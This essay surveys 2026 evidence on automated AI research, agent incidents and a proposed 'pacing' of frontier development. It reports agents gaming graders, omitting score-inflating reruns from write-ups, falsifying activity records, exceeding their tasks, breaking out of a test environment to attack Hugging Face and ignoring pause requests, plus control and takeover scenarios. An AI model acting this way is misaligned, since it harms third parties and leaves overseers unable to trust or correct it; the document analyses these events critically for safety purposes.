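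Some of their evidence came from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person twelve hours. The length used to double every seven months and has recently been doubling about every four. If that continues, in 2027 AI would be able to do tasks that take a person weeks. But the model only has to succeed half the time in these measurements, and it doesn't choose the tasks.

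The same limit applies to the most dramatic figure in the essay. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warned that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that nobody should expect a real training run to become 52 times faster. The comparison does show that Claude has become extremely good at repeatedly trying a change and timing the result.

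In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude agents ran experiments on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected score was what the weak supervisor achieves alone, and the highest was what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed roughly 23 percent of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 total hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute.

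The agents proposed and designed every experiment themselves, which is a real step beyond writing code. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents also worked for 800 hours, far more than two people work in a week. Being able to work that much is an advantage, but it means the test doesn't compare the quality of the agents' ideas with the researchers' over equal hours of work.

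Favaro and Clark came closest to measuring judgement with a study of real research sessions from early 2026. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what had happened up to then, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model's suggestion or the human's was better. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64 percent.

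The 64 percent doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because it is easier to improve on someone's mistakes than on their good decisions. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 percent is more informative, because the human choices stayed the same while the models changed, although the judge was itself a version of Claude.

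The agents did less well in outside tests of whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

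Neither Sol nor Fable came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of it, but the method made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for that. Sol also seemed to have copied earlier techniques. Fable's method did not help at all. Two newer models did not match the paper's results either, though they probably knew the paper from their training data. GPT-6 Astra, the better of the two, partly rebuilt the published method without mentioning it. This suggests that models still have difficulty carrying out good ideas, as well as coming up with them.

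Epoch's result is compatible with Anthropic's 97 percent because the two used different standards. Anthropic compared its agents with a week's work by two people, while Epoch used a finished paper that had succeeded. Epoch's standard is demanding, since many human attempts at a new training method also fail, and Epoch has so far used only one paper. But a system that builds its successor would have to meet such standards repeatedly.

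*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) found a similar weakness. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from work not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents lacked creativity and judgement. The article adds that even if more targeted training fixed that, a shortage of compute or real-world data might still slow progress.

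Favaro and Clark answered the objection about judgement by arguing that most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, they wrote, and brilliant new ideas come years apart. Claude might therefore advance the frontier without ever having much taste. This argument is more persuasive for faster progress than for recursive self-improvement. If people must always supply the judgement, Amdahl's law still applies, and the time they need limits the speed of the whole process.

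Many forecasters nevertheless expect full automation soon. In May, Clark told Axios that there was a better than 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They meant, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The most bullish of them had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 percent. The size of the revision shows that they took METR's estimate seriously and that such forecasts are unsettled.

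Even full automation would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems suddenly improve at enormous speed. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models do more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The loop speeds up only if each turn boosts the next one enough. Davidson thought that METR's finding ruled out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute would hold progress back, because progress had already doubled without hitting that limit, though it could still hit it later. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

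The second premise is hard to reject as Favaro and Clark worded it. They wrote that recursive self-improvement *could* come sooner than most institutions are ready for, and the trend in the models' abilities supports that. The claim that it will arrive in 2027 depends on the models overcoming the weaknesses Epoch found in October, and rising benchmark scores cannot show that they will.

### Would people lose control, and would time help?

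The third premise rests mostly on reasoning, especially the scenario in which misalignment compounds as models build their successors. People might understand the flaws less with each generation because they do less of the work, but nobody has shown this happening.

However, assessments of automated research have found one part of the problem. In Epoch's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and transcripts showed they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's omitted them, so Owen and Bye warned that a human would have to check all of the AI's research carefully. If models build their successors, write-ups like these will influence how the next model is trained, and fewer people will have checked the experiments behind them.

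Some of Anthropic's staff already find it hard to keep up. The company quoted an employee who, on days when everything breaks, realizes "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". One remark proves little, but Anthropic has also found that its people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. If people check a smaller share of the models' work, they have fewer chances to catch a mistake before it spreads, so it is reasonable to think that recursive self-improvement would raise the risk of losing control, though nobody can say by how much. The agents that attacked real targets later in 2026 made the worry more concrete, but people had built those models.

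The fourth premise has the least direct evidence. One argument for it is that institutions do not speed up when AI does. Favaro and Clark wrote that more intelligence cannot "hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". If AI now makes two years of progress in one, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law will regulate models twice as far behind the frontier as before. Slower development would reduce that gap.

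It is harder to say whether alignment research would benefit as much. Some of it needs only people, time and existing models, and researchers could do a lot more of it before the next generation arrives. But Anthropic's 97 percent came from AI agents working on an alignment problem, and stronger models might find solutions that present ones can't, in which case slowing capabilities would also delay some of the help. The case for extra time is strongest if current models are already useful in safety research and people use the time for that.

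A slowdown also has to apply to every developer near the frontier, which is why Favaro and Clark wanted one that the leading developers could verify. Their measurements inside Anthropic could not show whether such a slowdown is possible.

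## Loss of human control: the agent incidents of 2026

An AI system is out of control only when people can no longer correct, restrict or stop it. An agent can ignore its instructions, break into another company's computers and do real damage while its developer can still shut it down. In the second half of 2026, several different kinds of event added to the fear that people were losing control of AI, and some of them may have had nothing to do with AI.

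| Kind of event | What happens | Can people still stop the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its task | It does things that its instructions did not cover or did not allow | Usually |
| An agent leaves a test environment | It reaches computers or networks that its developers meant to keep from it | Usually, once somebody notices |
| Lasting loss of control | It carries on although people are trying to correct, restrict or stop it | No |
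| People attack with AI | Somebody directs an AI to break into a system or do other damage | The attackers can, but their victims may not be able to |
| An ordinary network failure | Equipment or software breaks | There is no AI to stop |

The categories can overlap. An agent that leaves its test environment to attack a stranger's server has also exceeded its task. If it found a way to keep running after its developer tried to switch it off, people would lose control of it permanently.

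### What OpenAI's agents did in July

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called this the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system designing and carrying out such an attack. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It was written by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day, 26 August.

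OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. In the test, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on a research model that the company never intended to release.

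Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and almost all the tasks that the agents later discussed came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up. On 8 July, a stuck agent found a way to leave messages for others on a shared internal service. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

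Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had reason to think that the grading software would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. On 11 July hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the grader worked. But OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

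OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive slightly differently. OpenAI wrote that a main cause of the incident was agents looking up solutions online. METR found that learning how to trick the grader mattered more, since many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. Neither explanation involves a plan that went beyond the test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood also described the agents as seeking a score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme.

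About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90 percent joined quickly. In their written reasoning, agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway. One hesitated to harm a real company's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Amodei was referring partly to this when he called the swarm a "fanatically devoted collective".

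The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained complete control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. During the intrusion, they also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. The agents then targeted OpenAI's internal network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI said its customers' data and its products were unaffected. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei considered the economic damage minimal.

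The attack lasted about three days, or four if it began when agents first tried leaked Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. Some accounts get its length or date wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives its length as six days, but that is the period covered by METR's records of the message board.

An essay in Nautilus, an American science magazine, reportedly dated the attack to September. That is two months late, since Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Amodei made the attack one of his two main reasons for slowing AI down in September, so a writer who first heard of it that month could easily have assumed it was new. Searches have not found the essay. The nearest match, Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026), came out on 24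 September and is mostly about Asimov's three laws of robotics and why they tend to fail in his stories.

### Had OpenAI lost control?

The agents clearly exceeded their task and left their test environment. Whether OpenAI had also lost control depends on why nobody stopped them between 8 and 19 July. The main reason is that the people who could have stopped them did not know what was happening. OpenAI began stopping the test runs when a security alert led it to the agents on 19 July. It could still shut them down because it was running them itself, and its account does not describe any of them copying the model to computers elsewhere. Much of the activity had died away a week earlier, when a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, for reasons METR does not know.

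OpenAI should have known sooner. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since 12 May, and in late May an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled an outage that agents caused in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They closed one security hole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the first message board. Then they restarted the tests. By 8 July, agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

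The best evidence in the episode for the claim that models could escape human control is that OpenAI tried to restrict its agents and they found other ways out within days. But OpenAI had not understood what it was dealing with, and a company that did might have kept the tests switched off.

Another worrying finding is that about 7 percent of the agents METR studied had successfully falsified part of the record that developers use to see what an agent has done. METR saw only small trials, and in the cases it examined the agents were trying to deceive the automated grader, not people. But an altered record would mislead a human reader too, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful forgeries. The agents' administrator access to OpenAI's cluster is also troubling, because an AI that controls the machines meant to contain it may be able to interfere with attempts to shut it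 down.

OpenAI ran these tests with weaker safeguards than its customers get. It later found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but had not turned it on for these tests. OpenAI says the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

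OpenAI made both findings itself, in hindsight, and its monitoring may have been better at spotting this behaviour in late August than in July. METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards. It also did not cover whether the agents would have been willing to do something much worse in other circumstances, which is what one would most like to know.

The blogger Karl Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, complained that stories like this treat software as if it were human and play down the human failures behind them. He is right about the failures. OpenAI left its monitors off, gave agents impossible tasks and missed a warning in May. But controlling an AI system largely consists of people running monitors, setting tasks and noticing warnings properly, so these mistakes are part of the evidence about whether control will last. The effect on Hugging Face was also much the same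 whether or not the agents "wanted" anything.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" showing that loss-of-control incidents were now possible, but it did not say that it had lost control. A caption in Fortune's article on the two reports, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), went further and said the agents had "escaped its control". The caption fairly describes eleven days in July, but it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that the agents were still at large.

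### Anthropic's tests and a second incident at OpenAI

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in July. According to Axios, they happened in cybersecurity tests for which the company had turned off its models' usual safeguards against hacking. In one, a mistake in setting up an outside test environment left the model connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access.

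Nolan mentions only two incidents from late July, including the British one, so the totals in the press depend on what each writer counted.

These two cases are weaker evidence of escape than the attack on Hugging Face, because Claude already had internet access and did not need to break out of anything. It still exceeded its task, which is bad in itself. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had shown "motivated reasoning" by assuming it was in a simulation and keeping to that assumption even after it found evidence that the internet was real. It was also willing to take harmful actions to finish its work.

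This is partly reassuring, because a model that treats its targets as imaginary has not set out to hurt real people. But it also means a developer can't count on a model to stop when the evidence changes. Instructions to spare live systems won't protect anybody if an agent can convince itself that a live system is a practice target.

Anthropic's incidents were less severe than OpenAI's, as Amodei acknowledged, but they count against the idea that OpenAI was simply careless. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports further evidence against that idea from METR's earlier work, which had documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against their developers' and users' intentions.

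In September, OpenAI had another, smaller incident. A research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, as it later disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This was at most a breach of the test environment, and OpenAI was able to halt the work. The timing was still awkward, because less than a month earlier OpenAI had told the public how it was isolating its models better.

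By then there was good evidence that frontier agents can get past technical barriers, cooperate against their instructions and go unnoticed for days if nobody is monitoring them. AFP's phrase about signs that models could escape human control, an exaggeration in June, had become reasonable. "Could" is still the right word, though, because OpenAI was able to stop its agents once it understood what they were doing.

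### The outages of November

Fears of an escaped AI returned in November, when a series of large computer failures struck. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Кібератаки, ШІ чи випадковість* (2026) dates them from 12 to 17 November. On the first day, a faulty router in Arkansas brought down American air traffic communications. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights in the longest shutdown of US aviation since the 11 September 2001 attacks, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency also had failures. Rumours of a coordinated cyberattack spread online, and people in the United States and Britain began panic buying generators and emergency supplies.

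The explanations were ordinary. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, collected them for Axios:

- The Federal Aviation Administration said that a flood of network traffic had destabilized old equipment.
- Microsoft blamed a months-old bug combined with more traffic and less server capacity than usual.
- Chase blamed a software bug of its own, which delayed transactions involving other banks.
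- United Airlines, which briefly delayed departures, cited only a technology problem.

There was no evidence of hacking with AI, and the experts Walker interviewed thought the failures had little in common. Downdetector, a website where people report faults, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. But there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

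AI may have played an indirect part. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing. Some experts said AI models now find security flaws so quickly that companies are rushing out software updates, which can break things. This is plausible in general, but the explanations above show little sign of it. Microsoft's bug was months old, the aviation failure began with a router, and Chase did not say where its bug came from. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, said that such cascading failures have happened for decades and have nothing to do with using AI to write code.

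Even if hasty patches contributed to the outages, the people who installed them were trying to protect their systems, and no agent was acting against anyone's instructions. The outages are evidence of how fragile important networks are, but they have no bearing on whether AI can escape control.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

On 12 September, Amodei wrote that he worried a swarm like OpenAI's could be capable, within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled from a distance. He wrote that this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say that it would probably happen.

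His forecast assumes that the next swarm will be much more capable but about as misaligned as the last one. The gain in capability is easy to believe. The July agents had already found previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving suggests that they can improve a great deal in a year. But keeping control of the whole internet, which runs on an enormous variety of machines, is much harder than breaking into one company. The July swarm also had obvious weaknesses. Its members got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and never found a general method of fooling the grader, though many of them were working on one.

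The second half is less certain because OpenAI is trying to keep it from coming true. The company is now training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust orders from agents that have no authority to give them. If this works, a more capable swarm might never form. The September incident suggests that containment was still a problem, but it provides little evidence about whether the training is helping.

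A swarm would also have to go unnoticed for long enough to spread. OpenAI now requires monitoring for the kind of tests that went wrong in July, which should make a repeat there less likely. It also expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and their users may not monitor them at all. Criminals could even direct a swarm to build a botnet, which wouldn't require the model to be misaligned. Outsiders can find it hard to tell such an attack from one that no person directed. When Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, OpenAI had not yet discovered that its own agents were responsible.

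"Persistent" may be the most doubtful part of the forecast. A frontier model needs specialised chips that most hijacked devices don't have, so a swarm would have to keep running in a data centre, where somebody could switch it off. But the botnet could run on much simpler software and might keep doing damage after the agents that built it were gone.

Defenders would also use AI. In a statement quoted in Pueyo's *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, Hugging Face said that its own AI had let it do in hours what would usually take days. Pueyo also reports that the company first tried frontier models, but their makers' restrictions on hacking hindered its defence. The AI companies could at least fix that problem before the next attack.

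Agents like these might seek a botnet as a tool, even though the July swarm was only after a passing grade. OpenAI saw some agents stop working on their own tasks and begin gathering credentials and access that could be useful to the group later. A swarm pursuing only test scores could still hijack a great many computers if it came to treat them as a way to get those scores.

Some sceptics reject the whole discussion. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considered anxiety about AI rational but called the debate of mid-September "absurd and irresponsible". The sceptics have a point about the forecast, which depends heavily on the personal judgement of the head of a company that sells the technology. The attack on Hugging Face is better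 documented. Hugging Face reported it before OpenAI did, and outside investigators had more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts to work from, although they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The July attack therefore makes a larger and more damaging one credible, but Amodei's claims about the entire internet and the 6 to 12 months remain guesses. He was describing what could happen if capabilities grow faster than safeguards, to argue that AI companies should slow down enough for safeguards to keep up.

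## Pacing instead of pausing: the plan of September 2026

Amodei took the name of his September plan from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of AI companies. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, all from companies that build frontier models, and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Amodei among them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it had 1,324 signers by 2 August, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

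According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signers wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Favaro and Clark had asked for a similar option in June. The letter did not ask anybody to slow down, and OpenAI endorsed it in equally conditional terms, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Mowshowitz argued, with good reason, that without early groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate when they need to or have to use much worse methods.

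Less than seven weeks later, Amodei decided it was time to slow down. His reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and the speed-up in AI development since about the summer. This was a change from an earlier essay, in which he had called the idea of even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable".

### Where pacing ends and pausing begins

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Pacing lets training continue, unlike a pause, though many rules could count as either.

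A rule could require every company to leave three months between one frontier model and the next. If the gap is between releases, the rule is a form of pacing, because training continues. It is quite weak, because a company could spend the three months using its unreleased model to build the next one. If the rule instead forbids starting a new training run for three months after the last one ends, every company pauses after each model. A company that needs six months to train a model would finish one every nine months instead of every six, so its progress would slow by a third. Over a few years, these short pauses would look like pacing. They might not slow anything if researchers used each gap to find better training methods and then made a bigger improvement with the next model.

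A freeze on one kind of training is harder to classify as pacing or a pause. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If companies stopped using it only for hacking tasks, their models would keep improving at nearly everything else, which is pacing. If they stopped using it altogether, they could still pretrain models. But if most of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning, frontier models would hardly improve, and the freeze would in effect be a pause.

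A cap on capability has no effect on a company until the company's models reach it. The company can then still train cheaper or faster models, but not more capable ones, so its frontier development is paused. A cap that rises on fixed dates paces development, and one that never rises is a permanent ban. The version closest to Amodei's definition rises only when evaluators confirm that the safeguards are good enough. Developers would barely notice such a rule if safety research went well. If it went badly, evaluators would keep refusing to raise the cap, and frontier development would stop until the safeguards improved.

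Pacing can become a pause if the condition is strict enough, because "adequate time" has no upper limit. Without such a condition, pacing is only a delay, and nobody knows whether it is long enough.

### The three steps

Amodei proposed three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuous, employee-like access. They check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
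2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic could take only the first step by itself. It committed to doing so at once, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. But letting in evaluators does not slow Anthropic down. The limits on speed come in the second step, which needs its rivals' cooperation. A reasonable defence of this order is that no company would accept a speed limit if it could not tell whether its competitors were keeping to it.

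### How an embedded evaluator works

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives several reasons why this is inadequate. A company may use a misaligned model internally long before releasing it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and testing the model alone reveals little about them. A model may also recognize that it is being tested.

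Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the matter. But the attack on Hugging Face supports its argument, because a test before release would not have covered the research model that most of the agents ran on.

Companies also publish their own safety reports, and Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator inside the company can look for what the report leaves out.

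Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The terms, as Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, described them for Ukrainian readers, are fairly generous:

- Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
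- Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.
- METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.
- METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was redacted.

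METR's November assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, but it is not a fair test of the October rules. The work began in August under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, though METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions are still a warning of how much a company may want to hide. The October rules could also prove loose in practice if many facts about training count as details of architecture.

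Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. It had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The other companies were slower. Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, but by mid-October the company had announced no plan to do so, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

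### Is it like supervising a bank?

Amodei and Anthropic compare the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. These examiners see a bank's records as its staff do and can notice a danger before the bank fails.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, argued that the comparison to bank supervisors leaves out the important part, which is that the government requires them and the threat of heavy fines makes banks listen. He found the plan more like the relationship between Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

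Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers paid them, they would not be independent. If they earned a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk did, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. The October arrangement deals with the first problem. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic does not pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees and relies on individuals, charities and government bodies. But this probably makes the second problem worse, since a charity can't match the salaries of a company worth a trillion dollars or more.

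METR's ties to AI companies are social as well as financial. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to decline the job. Gyges also thought that METR had too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

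The published terms weaken this criticism, because an evaluator that can publish without permission can embarrass a company, and a listed company has reason to fear that. METR has also published unwelcome findings before, such as its view that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's warning threshold. But Gyges and Karpf are right that METR lacks authority. It can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run, and Anthropic adopted the arrangement voluntarily. The arrangement may be enough to catch an honest mistake, but it would be much less useful against a company that had decided to hide something or was willing to dismiss the evaluators.

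### What would the extra time be for?

Amodei's case for slowing down depends on what people would do with the extra time. It is sound only if at least these three claims are true: that extra time was of little use in 2023, that it is useful now, and that a year or two is enough to make a difference.

Amodei thought the pause some people wanted in 2023 made little sense because the models could not yet act coherently as agents or do much deceiving, manipulating or hacking. In his view, slowing down to study their alignment risks would have been like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria".

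This argument is persuasive for experiments on models, but much less so for everything else. Legislatures could have used the time to write laws, and researchers could have worked on ways to verify a slowdown, neither of which needs a capable model. Favaro and Clark had said that arms control arrangements took decades to build, so an earlier start would have helped. Amodei himself counts time for public debate among the benefits of pacing, and that debate could also have happened in 2023. But the 2023 letter asked for only six months, which would not have been enough for much of this.

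Waiting until models are dangerous enough to be worth studying also makes it harder to slow down, because by then the companies are earning far more money and each has more to lose.

He next claims that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The incidents of 2026 support this, because researchers could study real agents that deceived graders and cooperated against their instructions. The main objection is that lessons from these models may not apply to later ones. Anthropic's agents nearly solved a problem about supervising stronger models, but the result did not transfer cleanly even to the larger models the company already sells.

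Companies must also spend the extra time on safety. Amodei says they must use it wisely, but slower training would free people and chips that companies could use for new products instead. An evaluator could report that a company had done this, but the company would be breaking a commitment only if it had promised a specific amount of safety work.

The plan's boldest claim is that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. How much companies would have to slow down to gain that time depends on how close those levels are. If AI would reach them in *R* years at the present pace, gaining *T* extra years would require slowing development to *R* / (*R* + *T*) of its present speed.

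| Time left at the present pace | Speed needed to gain one year | Speed needed to gain two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 67% of the present speed | 50% |
| 1 year | 50% | 33% |
| 6 months | 33% | 20% |

Amodei comes closest to giving a date when he says he fears that a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If that counts as a critical level, gaining a year or two would mean slowing development to between a half and a fifth of its present speed. If METR's estimate is right, halving the speed would only return Anthropic to roughly its pace of 2024 and most of 2025. Slowing to a fifth would be hard to tell from a pause, so the more urgent the danger is, the less pacing would differ from the pause Amodei wants to avoid.

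Other critics think a year or two would be far too little. Lifland argued that making the risk very small requires many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Some of this disagreement is about how far the risk should be reduced. In September Amodei claimed only that extra time could greatly reduce the risk, and two years of good research might do that while still leaving a risk that Lifland would consider unacceptable. Lifland also doubted that the United States could slow down for many years without China, whose AI companies are not that far behind.

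The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, repeated a comparison he had made in response to the September essay. He wrote that Amodei is like someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow to 50, when the only safe thing is to stop. The comparison works if the driver learns nothing on the way. Amodei believes that research on current models will show where the danger lies, in which case slowing down does help. But he has no good evidence that it will do so in time, and Häggström's driver would lose more by being wrong than by stopping unnecessarily.

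### Who should set the pace?

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published the essay. Altman had already said on a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's September reply, in which he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and called employee-like access for evaluators a great idea.

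Such agreement matters because none of these companies has much reason to slow down by itself. Whether or not its rivals slow down, a company does better against them by carrying on. Each may therefore keep racing even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down, which is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Endorsing an essay does not solve the dilemma, because it doesn't commit a company to slowing down. Altman promised to let evaluators in and welcomed consistent federal safety requirements, but neither is a promise to train models more slowly.

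Karpf mainly objected to these executives setting the pace at all. He accepted that Amodei was sincere and agreed that commercial incentives can push companies into a race to the bottom, but he saw those incentives as a reason not to trust the companies. Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", Karpf wrote, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf also thought that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any part that got in its way.

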